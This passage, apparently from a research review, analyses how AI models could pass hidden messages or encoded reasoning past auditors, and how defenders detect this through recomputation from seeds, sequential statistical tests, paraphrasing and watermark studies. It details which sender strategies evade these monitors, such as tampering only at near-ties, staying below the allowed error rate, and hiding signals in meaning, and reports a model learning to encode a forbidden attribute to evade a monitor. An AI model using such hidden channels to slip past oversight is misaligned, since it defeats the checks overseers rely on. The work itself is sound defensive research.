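An auditor may be part of the collusion. If a share s of audits goes to auditors that let hidden messages pass, the detection rate falls from d to d(1 − s). In the example with d = 0.5 and L = 9G, giving 40 percent of the audits to such auditors raises the required audit rate from 20 to 33 percent. If they handle more than 80 percent, no audit rate is enough. A copy of the sender's model is a risky auditor because it may recognize a code and have the same incentive as the sender to protect it.

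The agents in Cahyono's experiment audited each other, so it also shows what happens when a defender replaces an auditor. With the reward switched off, newcomers accepted none of the unverified work, while the remaining colluders still accepted between 56 and 99 percent of it. With the reward on, newcomers learned to accept it too. Pairs with a newcomer from a different model were colluding again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. But newcomers of the same model always rejected unverified work at first, and wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every case. An auditor that served only once and had no memory of earlier rounds would have been much harder to draw into collusion.

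Another option is to pay colluders to report one another, which raises the detection rate without requiring the auditor to recognize a code. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for robots and other physical agents. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins and loses it if the system manager confirms that it colluded. The money helps fund the reward for whoever reported it. In simulations and tests on real machines, the system performed almost as well as one without collusion. The design assumes an honest manager and independent, self-interested agents. The reward may not motivate copies of one model that share a goal to report each other.

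Detection also depends on which data the auditor examines. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers two firms whose bidding agents run on the same underlying model and never communicate. Suppose each agent bids high half the time and low half the time. If they act independently, their bids match half the time. If both base their bids on the same public data, the bids can match every time, even though each agent still bids high half the time. An auditor who examines only one firm's bids can't distinguish these cases, so d is zero no matter how many bids the auditor collects. Comparing the two agents' bids would reveal the pattern.

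### Payloads spread over many messages

A sender can make each message harder to recognize by spreading the payload thinly, but the auditor can respond by pooling evidence from many messages. Suppose an honest model writes "can" in 90 percent of the places where it could also write "is able to". Over 10,000 such places, chance alone typically moves the count by about 30, the square root of 10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1. A sender that changes 30 places from "can" to "is able to" therefore stays within normal variation. Over a million places, the typical variation is 300, so the sender can hide only ten times as many changes in a hundred times as much text.

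Andrew Ker's square-root law describes this for payloads spread over many messages or files. If the sender shifts some statistic by an amount ε in each of n messages, the total shift grows like nε. Random variation in the total grows only like √n, so the evidence against the sender grows like

nε/√n = ε√n

To keep this below a fixed level, the sender must reduce ε in proportion to 1/√n. The total payload is then roughly proportional to n × 1/√n = √n, and the payload per message shrinks toward zero.

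When the auditor reads a random share q of n messages, only qn of them provide evidence, so the safe payload grows like √(n/q). Checking one message in a hundred lets a sender hide about ten times as much as checking them all would.

The law holds only if the sender disturbs a statistic whose honest value the auditor knows. Perfectly secure steganography disturbs no statistic, so its payload can grow in direct proportion to the length of the text. The payload can also grow this way if the auditor is unsure of the honest value. For example, if the auditor knows only that honest models write "can" between 89 and 91 percent of the time, a sender can lower the rate from 90 to 89 percent and keep it there indefinitely. That allows 100 changes in 10,000 places and 10,000 changes in a million.

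The law can also fail in a way that helps the defender. If an honest model would never produce a certain output, a single instance proves tampering, however much other text the sender produces. Language models normally rule out few outputs because they choose their words at random. A defender can rule out many more by fixing the random numbers in advance.

### Re-running an output from its random seed

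*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops this method to counter the theft of a model's weights. In the paper's scenario, an attacker controls the server that runs the model and hides the weights in ordinary answers to users. The server is the sender, and an outside accomplice is the receiver. The defender records every prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number from which a program generates all its random numbers. A separate, trusted machine then regenerates a random sample of the answers.

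A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Many systems draw them with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token i with probability pᵢ, the program takes a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 from the seed and computes

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

It then chooses the token with the largest value of ln pᵢ + gᵢ. Any one seed determines the choice, and over many seeds each token is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ.

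Suppose the model gives "can" a probability of 0.6 and "may" a probability of 0.4, and the seed produces g = 0.2 for "can" and 1.1 for "may". Adding g to the log of each probability gives −0.31 for "can" and 0.18 for "may", so the server has to write "may". If it writes "can" to send a hidden bit, the trusted machine will detect that the word doesn't follow from the seed, even though "can" is plausible in context.

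The trusted machine checks an answer by feeding the finished text through the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and then repeating each draw separately. This is several times faster than generating the text again word by word, and a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the rest.

Even without cheating, two machines can get different results from the same computation, because computers round off their calculations and the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, all with the same seed. The text split into different continuations at about 5 percent of the points in the resulting tree of answers. When they ran a Llama model on a machine they controlled, the text split at only 0.2 percent of points.

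The verifier therefore scores each token by how easily rounding could explain it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use a simple form of the score:

score = ln Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

Here Δ is the gap between the winning total and the total for the token the server returned, σ is the assumed size of the rounding errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The returned token, "can", has Δ = 0.49. With σ = 0.1, its score is about −8, below a threshold of −5, so the verifier flags it. With σ = 1, its score is about −1 and it passes. A more tolerant verifier raises fewer false alarms but lets the server choose tokens freely at more positions in the output.

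If m tokens would pass the audit at some position, the server can hide at most log₂ m bits there. This limit is zero when only the token generated from the seed would pass. Over a whole text, the server can leak no more than the sum of these limits, whatever code it uses.

Scores alone didn't work well enough, because about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from the largest model got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also look at each token's probability before the random numbers are added. A token that has a failing score but is among, say, the eight most likely counts as suspicious and can carry at most 3 bits. A failing token outside that group counts as dangerous and could carry about 16 bits, as much as a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

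They tested the method on four open models, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 percent of the information could still leak. They estimate that a theft that would have taken about a day would then take more than 200 days.

The false-positive rate is unclear. The abstract gives it as 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. A 500-token answer would have five false flags at the higher rate, compared with one false flag in every twenty such answers at the lower rate. The paper has no results table that would show which figure is correct, although its graphs show the rate in percent.

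The factor of 200 is relative to an attacker who can fill the output with raw data. An attacker who had to make the text look natural would start from a lower rate and lose less. A limit that protects a huge file from being leaked may also do little against coordination. Half a percent of 16 bits per token is 0.08 bits, which allows up to 40 bits in a 500-token answer, enough to name a meeting place or give a signal to begin.

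Tighter limits are possible if the receiver doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, rounding left a choice of tokens at about 2 percent of positions, usually between two candidates. Rinberg and colleagues prove that a server with limited time to search for favorable wordings can then send only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits per 500-token answer.

The limit is lower still, at about 0.0003 bits per token, if the server has to commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next. The formula that Rinberg and colleagues give for this case yields 0.86 bits per token for these values, which is too high because it treats every token outside the server's control as wrong. With two candidates, such a token matches the hidden bit half the time by chance, so the 98 percent of tokens outside the server's control are equivalent to coin tosses.

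The trusted machine can check a small part of the traffic. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 will include at least one of them with probability 99 percent, however many messages there are in total. A sample of 12,460 will include at least a hundred with the same probability. If only one message in a million contains hidden data, 460 random checks would find it less than once in 2,000 tries.

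Random audits depend on the verifier running trustworthy code and the records being complete. The attacker must also be unable to predict the sample, influence the seed, or send data by other routes, such as the timing of the answers. A server that could try about a thousand seeds and choose which answer to send could hide 10 bits in the text, and the text would still match a recomputation from its recorded seed.

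### Evidence that builds up over many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision. Raising an alarm for any mismatch would be useless, because in tests of four models by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. Most mismatches were near-ties, where a tiny rounding error is enough to change which token has the highest total. When the two highest totals were far apart, fewer than 0.1 percent of honest tokens were mismatches.

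Their method works like a series of bets against the server. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and picks an event that is rare in honest answers, such as a mismatch where the totals were far apart. Let r be the highest plausible rate of this event in honest traffic, estimated during a period when the server is known to be safe. After each answer the auditor updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(A − r))

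A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor has to choose before seeing the answer. With r = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with the event multiplies the stake by 5.5, and an answer without the event halves it. If honest answers trigger the event 10 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. If tampering raises the rate to 50 percent, the stake typically passes 200 after about ten answers.

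The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a stake that can't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of getting that high, however long the monitoring lasts. With another 0.5 percent allowed for errors in estimating r, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent over the whole life of the system. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven such bets, each with a different minimum gap between the totals, and average the stakes.

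The method was tested on two kinds of attacker. One could see the model's probabilities but not the seed, so its mismatches often fell where an honest machine would rarely make one. The alarm detected this attacker in all 1,000 resampled sequences of answers for each model, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never went off on honest traffic. But at the attack's estimated rates and typical answer lengths, the attacker would already have leaked roughly 130 to 740 bits by then.

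The other attacker knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties, where rounding errors also change them. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught this attacker when it sent 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest runs produced more errors, the method never caught the attacker within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. The attacker could send about 2,100 bits in those 250 answers. At the same rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 trillion tokens. The method therefore protects weights much better than it stops short messages between models.

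Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues as an alarm that went off at the first token classified as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly all honest sequences and missed the attacker without the seed, whose tokens were always among the most likely. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose that alarm rule themselves, so the result doesn't show that other ways of using the scores would fail.

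Waiting longer would not necessarily catch the quieter attacker. The auditor has to allow for an honest error rate above the one measured, and a sender can hide in the difference. Suppose 10 of 125 honest answers trigger one of the seven events, a rate of 8 percent. With the safety margin that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use, the allowed rate r would be about 19 percent. A sender that keeps every event below its r is unlikely ever to trigger the alarm, so its payload can grow in proportion to the traffic and the square-root law no longer protects the defender. With a hundred times as many honest answers, r would fall to about 9 percent. The auditor would also have to repeat the measurement after any change in the software or in the kind of prompts users send.

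Both attacks relied on the receiver seeing the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some companies don't reveal. Hiding them would block these codes, but an attacker could still use a slower one that the receiver can decode from the text alone.

Recomputation catches a server that departs from its model, but not a model that produces the signal itself. If a model has learned a code, the trusted machine runs the same weights and reproduces the signal. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Their method can stop a server from using perfectly secure steganography, which hides the payload in the random draw, but encoded reasoning and learned codes pass the check because they are part of the model's normal output.

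## Tests of paraphrasing against codes built by researchers

Paraphrasing can disrupt a learned code that would pass recomputation, because it changes the text regardless of where the signal came from. The main evidence that it works is a benchmark Roger and Greenblatt published in 2023.

### Random bits in ordinary answers

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model can gain from encoded reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give users the political answers they wanted to hear. To guess a user's politics, the model had to work out which presidential election the user's biography referred to, and it did this poorly without writing anything down. It matched the user's views 54 percent of the time when it answered directly. A version that learned to begin with one of 18 harmless sentences, each standing for a different election, matched them 80 percent of the time. Opening with one of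 these sentences at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the hidden information. However, the model had to learn the code from 2,000 worked examples, and in two of six training runs it never used the code accurately.

Models of the time didn't seem to use such codes on their own. Earlier work had found that the exact wording of a chain of thought made little difference to how well models solved math and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt therefore built the codes themselves, as programs that could call a language model any number of times, do calculations too long for a model to do internally, and share keys in advance. If these programs hide information at least as well as any model could, the amount they get past the paraphraser is an upper limit on the amount a model could.

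In each trial, a program received a question and a string of random bits, and had to hide the bits in a good answer to the question. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits from the new version. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after the rewrite. A code that made the answers worse counted as unrealistic, because ordinary training would discourage a model from using it.

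Two of the six codes biased the word choices of Llama2-7B-Chat, as a text watermark does. The other four used prompts instructing GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 to hide a payload of 4 to 30 bits in a feature of the answer, such as its opening sentence or an irrelevant detail, or to choose its own hiding place.

Roger and Greenblatt took questions from two datasets. They used 256 examples from AlpacaEval, which contains varied instructions, many of them open-ended. They also used 254 multiple-choice math problems from AQUA-RAT, whose solutions leave less freedom. For the math problems, GPT-4 judged only the written reasoning, since a final answer such as "C" is trivial to paraphrase.

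The plain paraphraser had instructions to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information, so a faithful rewrite will preserve a payload hidden in an irrelevant detail. The context-aware paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

### From recovered messages to bits

To estimate how much information survived, Roger and Greenblatt counted perfect recoveries. If the payload is n bits long and the decoder recovers it without error in a share f of trials, the estimated capacity per answer is

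C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long payloads, this is close to nf − H(f). If 5 percent of 30-bit payloads arrive intact, the estimate is 1.2 bits. The formula assumes that a rewrite either leaves the whole message intact or scrambles it completely.

That assumption can lead to a large underestimate of the leak. Suppose a paraphraser flips each of 30 bits with probability 0.1. Only about 4 percent of payloads then arrive intact, so the estimate is 1 bit, but the true capacity is about 16 bits, which a sender could approach by using error correction across many answers. Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that their formula gives too low a figure. They also tried two other estimates on the math problems and got similar results. One of these treats each bit separately and would detect the leak in this example.

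All three estimates depend on how good the decoder is. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) instructed models to hide messages in 7,200 answers, with no paraphraser involved. In 168 of the answers, the message was present but the decoding model missed it. Given the same 158 texts, Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Two of the six codes in the 2023 benchmark used a language model to decode the message, and those two also got the most information past the paraphraser. Their true capacity may be higher than the benchmark indicates, because a better decoder might recover more.

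Decoders can also err by returning a message that the text no longer encodes. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini-3.5-Flash still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases, possibly because it was correcting an apparent misspelling. The random bits in the 2023 benchmark avoid this problem because a decoder has no way to guess them.

### Three bits per kilobyte

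Some of the codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits, and only the codes that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. GPT-3.5-Turbo's math solutions averaged about 750 characters, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. Without paraphrasing, a perfectly secure code could send at most as many bits as the answers' entropy, which for Llama 2 averaged 521 bits on the math problems and 783 bits on AlpacaEval.

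Roger and Greenblatt attach two conditions to the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte. The paraphraser has to know the question, and something has to penalize answers that look odd. Without the penalty, a sender can put its payload in an invented name, which the paraphraser may take for a real one and copy. Suppose the receiver recognizes such a message with probability q, and the paraphraser independently recognizes and removes it with the same probability. An n-bit message then delivers about

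nq(1 − q)

bits on average. For n = 30, that is 7.5 bits if q is 0.5, and still 2.7 bits if q is 0.9. A cautious version of this code checked how suspicious its own answers looked and replaced the worst with ordinary ones. It avoided the penalty and still sent about 2 bits per answer.

Three bits per kilobyte is very little for encoded reasoning within a single answer, but agents that read a lot of each other's text could still exchange a good deal:

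| Text that the receiver reads | Hidden bits at 3 per kilobyte | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 3 | a choice among eight plans |
| 100 kilobytes | 300 | a sentence or two of compressed English |
| 10 megabytes | 30,000 | 600 words of uncompressed English |

The average can also understate the risk from short messages. By the formula above, 2 bits per answer could mean that a complete 30-bit message gets through 8 percent of the time. A sender that repeated the message in 30 answers would then have a 92 percent chance of delivering it intact at least once. Paraphrasing would therefore offer little protection, despite the low average, if the receiver could recognize the intact copy.

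### The paraphraser moves second

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that a developer would finish training the main model first and then train a paraphraser against it. They therefore left out codes that the paraphraser could learn to defeat, such as answers containing instructions to the paraphraser or layouts that it happens to copy unchanged. The experiments involved no training of either side. The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo with a prompt, and the senders used codes designed and tuned by hand.

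If a developer keeps the paraphraser running while training the main model, the model earns rewards only for signals that survive paraphrasing, so training could find signals that the paraphraser misses. The benchmark doesn't test a sender that adapts in this way. Its limit of 3 bits per kilobyte holds only if human-designed codes are at least as good as those that training would produce. Roger and Greenblatt thought either could be better, since models can't easily run complicated programs internally but might exploit irregularities of language that people overlook. The choice of paraphraser matters a lot even without an adaptive sender. In later tests by Anwar and colleagues, a mild paraphraser failed to disrupt even simple signals.

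### Weak enough to trust, able enough to rewrite

A paraphraser that is too weak to read the sender's code, and so can't preserve it, may also be too weak to understand the text. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, however, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites of GPT-4's math solutions kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. Quality did fall measurably on the open-ended questions.

GPT-3.5-Turbo might have been solving the math problems again and ignoring the text it was given. To check this, Roger and Greenblatt had it write new reasoning from scratch, in one version with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. They also tested GPT-4's final answer with the reasoning deleted. The context-aware paraphrases scored better than all of these, so they must have kept some of GPT-4's insights.

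A weaker model can't safely paraphrase two kinds of text. The first is text that it understands but can't replace with a good alternative. If the main model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, the choice of example could carry a hidden message, and replacing it might require writing a new explanation. A large prime number in a cryptographic program is a more extreme case, because the weaker model may suspect that someone chose the number for a reason but be unable to generate another.

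In the second, the paraphraser fails to identify which changes are safe. If two neighboring function calls in a program work equally well in either order, their order can carry one bit of a hidden message. But swapping them breaks the program if the second call depends on the first. Telling these cases apart can require a deep understanding of the whole codebase, so a cautious paraphraser will leave the order alone.

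Roger and Greenblatt suggest reducing the number of such choices before the paraphraser sees them. An evaluator could penalize obscure examples when a standard one exists, and primes that aren't from a common library. Coding rules could fix the order of calls when either order would work. Such rules also limit the model's freedom to give good but unusual answers.

Later work on rewriting with models of different sizes shows a similar tradeoff. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that larger models preserve meaning better, while small and medium-sized ones have more entropy in their wording. A smaller paraphraser may therefore change the original wording more but preserve less of its meaning. Program code leaves less room both to hide a signal and to remove one by paraphrasing, because most changes would make the code incorrect.

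If the best models become much more capable than the best model a developer can trust, the paraphraser will either lower the quality of the work or leave more of it unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt say they can't predict this problem with their method, since they tested only the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Rewriting everything or only suspicious answers

*STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a much smaller paraphraser, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Qwen and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters wrote the original answers. A dense code hid one bit in every token, and a sparse code hid one to four bits in a whole answer through its choice of synonyms. Both codes worked perfectly on unmodified text. For each kind of answer, the table gives the number out of 104 from which the receiver could no longer recover the full payload.

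| When the paraphraser acts | Dense code broken | Sparse code broken | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| When a sensitive detector raises an alarm | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| When a strict detector raises an alarm | 51 | 1 | 1 |

The rewriting was the same in every row, so the losses in the lower rows come entirely from the detector. The strict detector, set to avoid false alarms, caught only one of the sparse payloads.

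Some information may still get through when rewriting breaks a payload. After randomized rewriting, 54 percent of the bits the decoder returned for the dense code were correct, compared with 50 percent after deterministic rewriting. Dimgba and Williams caution that these bits are not independent, so the small excess doesn't establish a leak.

Randomness didn't improve the defense. A deterministic paraphraser, which always rewrites a given answer the same way, let one sparse payload through. With three random rewrites of each answer, sparse payloads survived in 10 of the 312 rewrites, which came from seven of the 104 answers. The senders used fixed codes and had not studied the paraphraser, so a fixed rewrite disrupted the codes as well as a random one did. Randomness should matter more against a sender that can learn how the paraphraser tends to rewrite text.

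In a follow-up with four rounds on 48 answers, the sender learned whether each payload had arrived and could switch to another code from a fixed list. By the second round it sent 19 bits under deterministic rewriting and 20 under randomized rewriting, up from 10 in the first. Every successful payload used the sparse code, which the detector often missed. The gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The sender also couldn't invent a new code or learn how the paraphraser chose its words, so the experiment is a weak test of adaptation.

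### What watermark removal adds

Research on text watermarks provides a second body of evidence, although most of the researchers wanted the hidden signal to survive. A watermark lets someone with a secret key check whether a particular model probably wrote a text. The developer is the sender, the detector is the receiver, and a person who paraphrases the text to disguise its origin is the defender. The payload is usually one bit, marked or unmarked.

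Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested a common type. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens together select part of the vocabulary as "green", and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a green token. The detector counts the green tokens, s, in a text of T tokens and computes

z = (s − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T)

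where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 100, z is about 8, far more than chance would produce.

Paraphrasing replaces many green tokens with ordinary ones, but some remain because the paraphraser reuses names, long words or whole phrases. If the text still has a fraction ε more green tokens than chance predicts, the detector needs about

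T = z²(1 − γ)/(γε²)

tokens to reach a given z. For γ = 0.25 and z = 4, that is 48 tokens if green tokens are twice as common as expected, 1,200 if they are 20 percent more common, and 19,200 if they are 5 percent more common. As with channel capacity, weakening the signal tenfold makes the receiver read a hundred times as much text.

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how often a watermark detector scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one, which would happen half the time by chance. Before paraphrasing, it did so more than 99.9% of the time. After GPT-3.5 or Dipper, a specialized paraphraser, rewrote the marked text, the rate was still above 85% at 200 tokens and above 90% at 600. Human volunteers were better at removing the watermark, but the detector could usually still find it with about 800 tokens of text, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

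More recent tests are less favorable to the watermark. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Their own watermark was detectable in 99.4 percent of unaltered 200-token texts. It survived well when they replaced 30 percent of the eligible words with synonyms, but was detected less than 10 percent of the time after paraphrasing by either model. None of the watermarks they tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older watermarks did worse than in the 2023 study, so better paraphrasers can't fully explain the drop.

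Paraphrasing with smaller models also removes much of the watermark signal. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested one watermark on two models against a 7-billion-parameter paraphraser. *OpenMarkX* (2025) compared two watermarks against a 9-billion-parameter paraphraser. All detection rates below are for thresholds that wrongly flag about one in a hundred unmarked texts.

| Test | Paraphraser | Marked texts still detected |
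|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Qwen2.5-7B, once | 35% and 57% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 25% and 32% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Qwen3.5-9B, three times in a row | 12% and 17% |
| Luan and colleagues, their own watermark | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna, once | under 10% |

Two more rounds of paraphrasing only about halved the detection rate. The rate fell to 3 percent or less when the paraphraser had access to the detector or the key and could pick the best of eight rewrites, but a defender facing an unknown code wouldn't have that access.

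In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed every detected watermark of two older kinds and 58 of 59 from SynthID, Google's system. However, before paraphrasing, the SynthID detector had recognized only 20 percent of the marked texts, and the detector for one of the older kinds only 30 percent. The signals were already faint, so the result is weak evidence about whether paraphrasing would remove stronger ones.

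A watermark that is undetectable in one text may still be detectable across many. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, rewrote 100 marked texts with Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. The average z-score fell from 8.43 to 0.93, compared with −0.52 for unmarked texts. Scores varied by more than a point from text to text, so a single text would often be ambiguous. But the two averages are about eight standard errors apart, so a receiver with all 100 texts could easily tell that they were marked, unless the rewriting itself raises the score of unmarked text. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) notes that some passages within a text keep a strong signal while the paraphraser changes others heavily, and proposes a detector that looks for the intact passages.

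Developers of watermarks in use also expect the signal to depend on a text's length and how freely it can be worded. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's evaluation of SynthID found more evidence of the watermark in longer texts and in texts with higher entropy. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method for future Claude models. Anthropic expects a complete rewrite to remove the watermark and light editing to leave some of it. The watermark is weaker in code and factual passages, where fewer word choices are suitable.

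These results can't be converted directly into bits per kilobyte. A watermark detector usually has to avoid false alarms, while a colluding model may act on a doubtful signal. If a sender marked half its texts to send a yes or no, a detection rate of 10 percent with 1 percent false alarms would convey 0.03 bits per text, and a detection rate of 32 percent would convey 0.15 bits. Both figures assume that the receiver uses only the alarm, though it would learn more from the underlying score.

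Watermarks that carry several bits are closer to a hidden message. *StealthInk* (2025) put 24 bits in 300 tokens and found that paraphrasing reduced the share of bits the detector read correctly. It calls surviving a paraphrase a major challenge for such watermarks, which agrees with the low capacities in the 2023 benchmark. Most of these signals depend on particular words, but *PASA* (2026) ties its watermark to the meaning of the text. It reports more consistent detection after paraphrasing than three other methods, with all of them limited to 1 percent false alarms.

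## Tests of paraphrasing against codes trained into models

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide the same fact in six ways so they could compare signals in a text's meaning with signals in its form. They then rewrote the model's texts with two paraphrasers, one mild and one aggressive.

The tests were meant to check a method that evaluators use to look for encoded reasoning, and that Anthropic has used on one of its Claude models. The evaluator paraphrases a model's chains of thought, trains one copy of an earlier version of the model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compares the two copies. If both perform equally well, the original wording apparently held nothing the model needed. But the copies would also perform equally well if the paraphraser had left a hidden signal intact, since both would then learn from it.

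### One hidden fact about a loan applicant

The task comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), in which a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized references to the applicant's nationality, which affected the loan's outcome. Through trial and error, the model learned to include the nationality in the summary in coded form.

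In Anwar and colleagues' version, every applicant is either English or Welsh, so the payload, the applicant's nationality, is a single bit. Nationality alone determines the correct decision, while the applicant's finances point to it only about 70 percent of the time. Finding the nationality in a summary therefore raises the highest accuracy a model can reach from about 70 percent to 100 percent.

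Anwar and colleagues trained codes into a model instead of waiting for them to emerge. For each code, they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, an explicit rule for hiding the nationality and had it write about 2,500 summaries. After discarding summaries that broke the rule or revealed the nationality openly, they trained a copy of the model on the rest without showing it the rule. They also trained the copy to read coded summaries and make the correct decision, so the same weights served as sender and receiver in separate runs.

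They planted two codes of each of three types:

- Structural signals are in a text's formatting. One code used the headings and the other used the style of the lists.
- Syntactic signals are in its wording. One code was a choice between two near-synonyms, and the other was a grammatical choice that ran through every sentence.
- Semantic signals are in what it says. One code changed which topics the summary covered, and the other changed how it interpreted the applicant's education and occupation.

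### What the two paraphrasers removed

Both paraphrasers were the original Qwen model with different instructions. The mild one had to keep the summary's structure and every detail while standardizing the wording. Its instructions were adapted from ones Anthropic had used for mathematical reasoning. The aggressive one had to assume that anything except the meaning might carry a message, and to choose its own words, sentence structure and layout.

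Each paraphraser rewrote 1,000 new summaries per code. The table shows how often the receiver then made the correct decision, averaged over three training runs.

| Type | Where the signal was | No paraphrasing | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Structural | List style | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Syntactic | Near-synonyms | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Syntactic | Grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
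| Semantic | Topics covered | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Semantic | Interpretation of facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser reduced only the grammatical signal to chance. Depending on the code, between 46 and 74 percent of the adjacent word pairs in its rewrites also appeared in the original, so it mostly rearranged existing phrases. It weakened the near-synonym code, but a sender that repeated the same bit in five summaries would still get it across about 97 percent of the time if the receiver took the majority and the errors were independent.

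The aggressive paraphraser weakened all four structural and syntactic signals. With near-synonyms, however, the receiver was right only 38 percent of the time, which is oddly worse than guessing. If both decisions are equally common, a receiver that reversed all its answers would be right 62 percent of the time. This is possibly because a paraphraser trying to avoid the original word often picks the closest alternative, which in this code stood for the opposite decision.

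Neither paraphraser weakened the semantic signals much. When the aggressive paraphraser rewrote summaries carrying the interpretation-based code, 83 percent of the word pairs were new, yet the receiver still made the correct decision essentially every time. This fits the semantic-entropy bound, under which even an ideal paraphraser preserves any information the sender has encoded in the meaning. The aggressive paraphraser was far from ideal, since it damaged the content of about one summary in six, but this rarely affected the signal.

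A defender who could see the loan application might do better against one of the two semantic codes. Some summaries written in that code raised topics that the application didn't mention, and the defender could delete those topics when paraphrasing. That wouldn't work against the other code, which gave a favorable or unfavorable reading of facts that were in the application. To block that code, the defender would have to remove the interpretation and pass on only the facts, which would make the summary less useful.

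In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) also found that signals in the kind of reasoning a model uses can survive ordinary paraphrasing. A paraphraser told to flatten that kind of reasoning cut exact recovery of the messages by 58 to 72 percentage points. To give such instructions, the defender must know or guess where the signal is.

The survival of semantic signals is consistent with Roger and Greenblatt's limit of about 3 bits per kilobyte. That limit allows one reliable bit in any text longer than about 330 characters, and a loan summary of several paragraphs is longer than that.

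Anwar and colleagues planted their codes by training on clean examples. They caution that signals arising during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may be noisier and easier for a paraphraser to disrupt. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against signals that nobody planted.

It also covers only one artificial task, and loan summaries leave a lot of room for interpretation. Mathematical reasoning leaves less, but the choice of which method to try first could still carry a signal. Each code used a single feature of the text, whereas a model might combine several.

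The sender in the loan experiment also only had to pass on a fact it already knew. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that current models readily learn to pass hidden messages but have much more trouble learning to reason in hidden form. The experiment is therefore better evidence about messages between models than about encoded reasoning.

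### The steganographic gap

The receiver's accuracy is a poor measure of how much of a signal a paraphraser has removed. After aggressive paraphrasing, the receiver got 74 percent of decisions right with the list-style code, but a model that knows nothing about the code can get nearly 70 percent right from the finances alone. The receiver's score is about halfway between chance and perfect, and most of that improvement over chance could come from the finances rather than the code. Accuracy can also fall because the paraphraser has deleted useful facts, which could be mistaken for removing the code.

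The steganographic gap corrects for this by comparing the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let Z be the text, Y the correct answer to some question, and X everything else that the two models know. U is the best score a model can expect on the question, which in this case is its accuracy. The usable information that each model gets from the text is its improvement when it reads Z:

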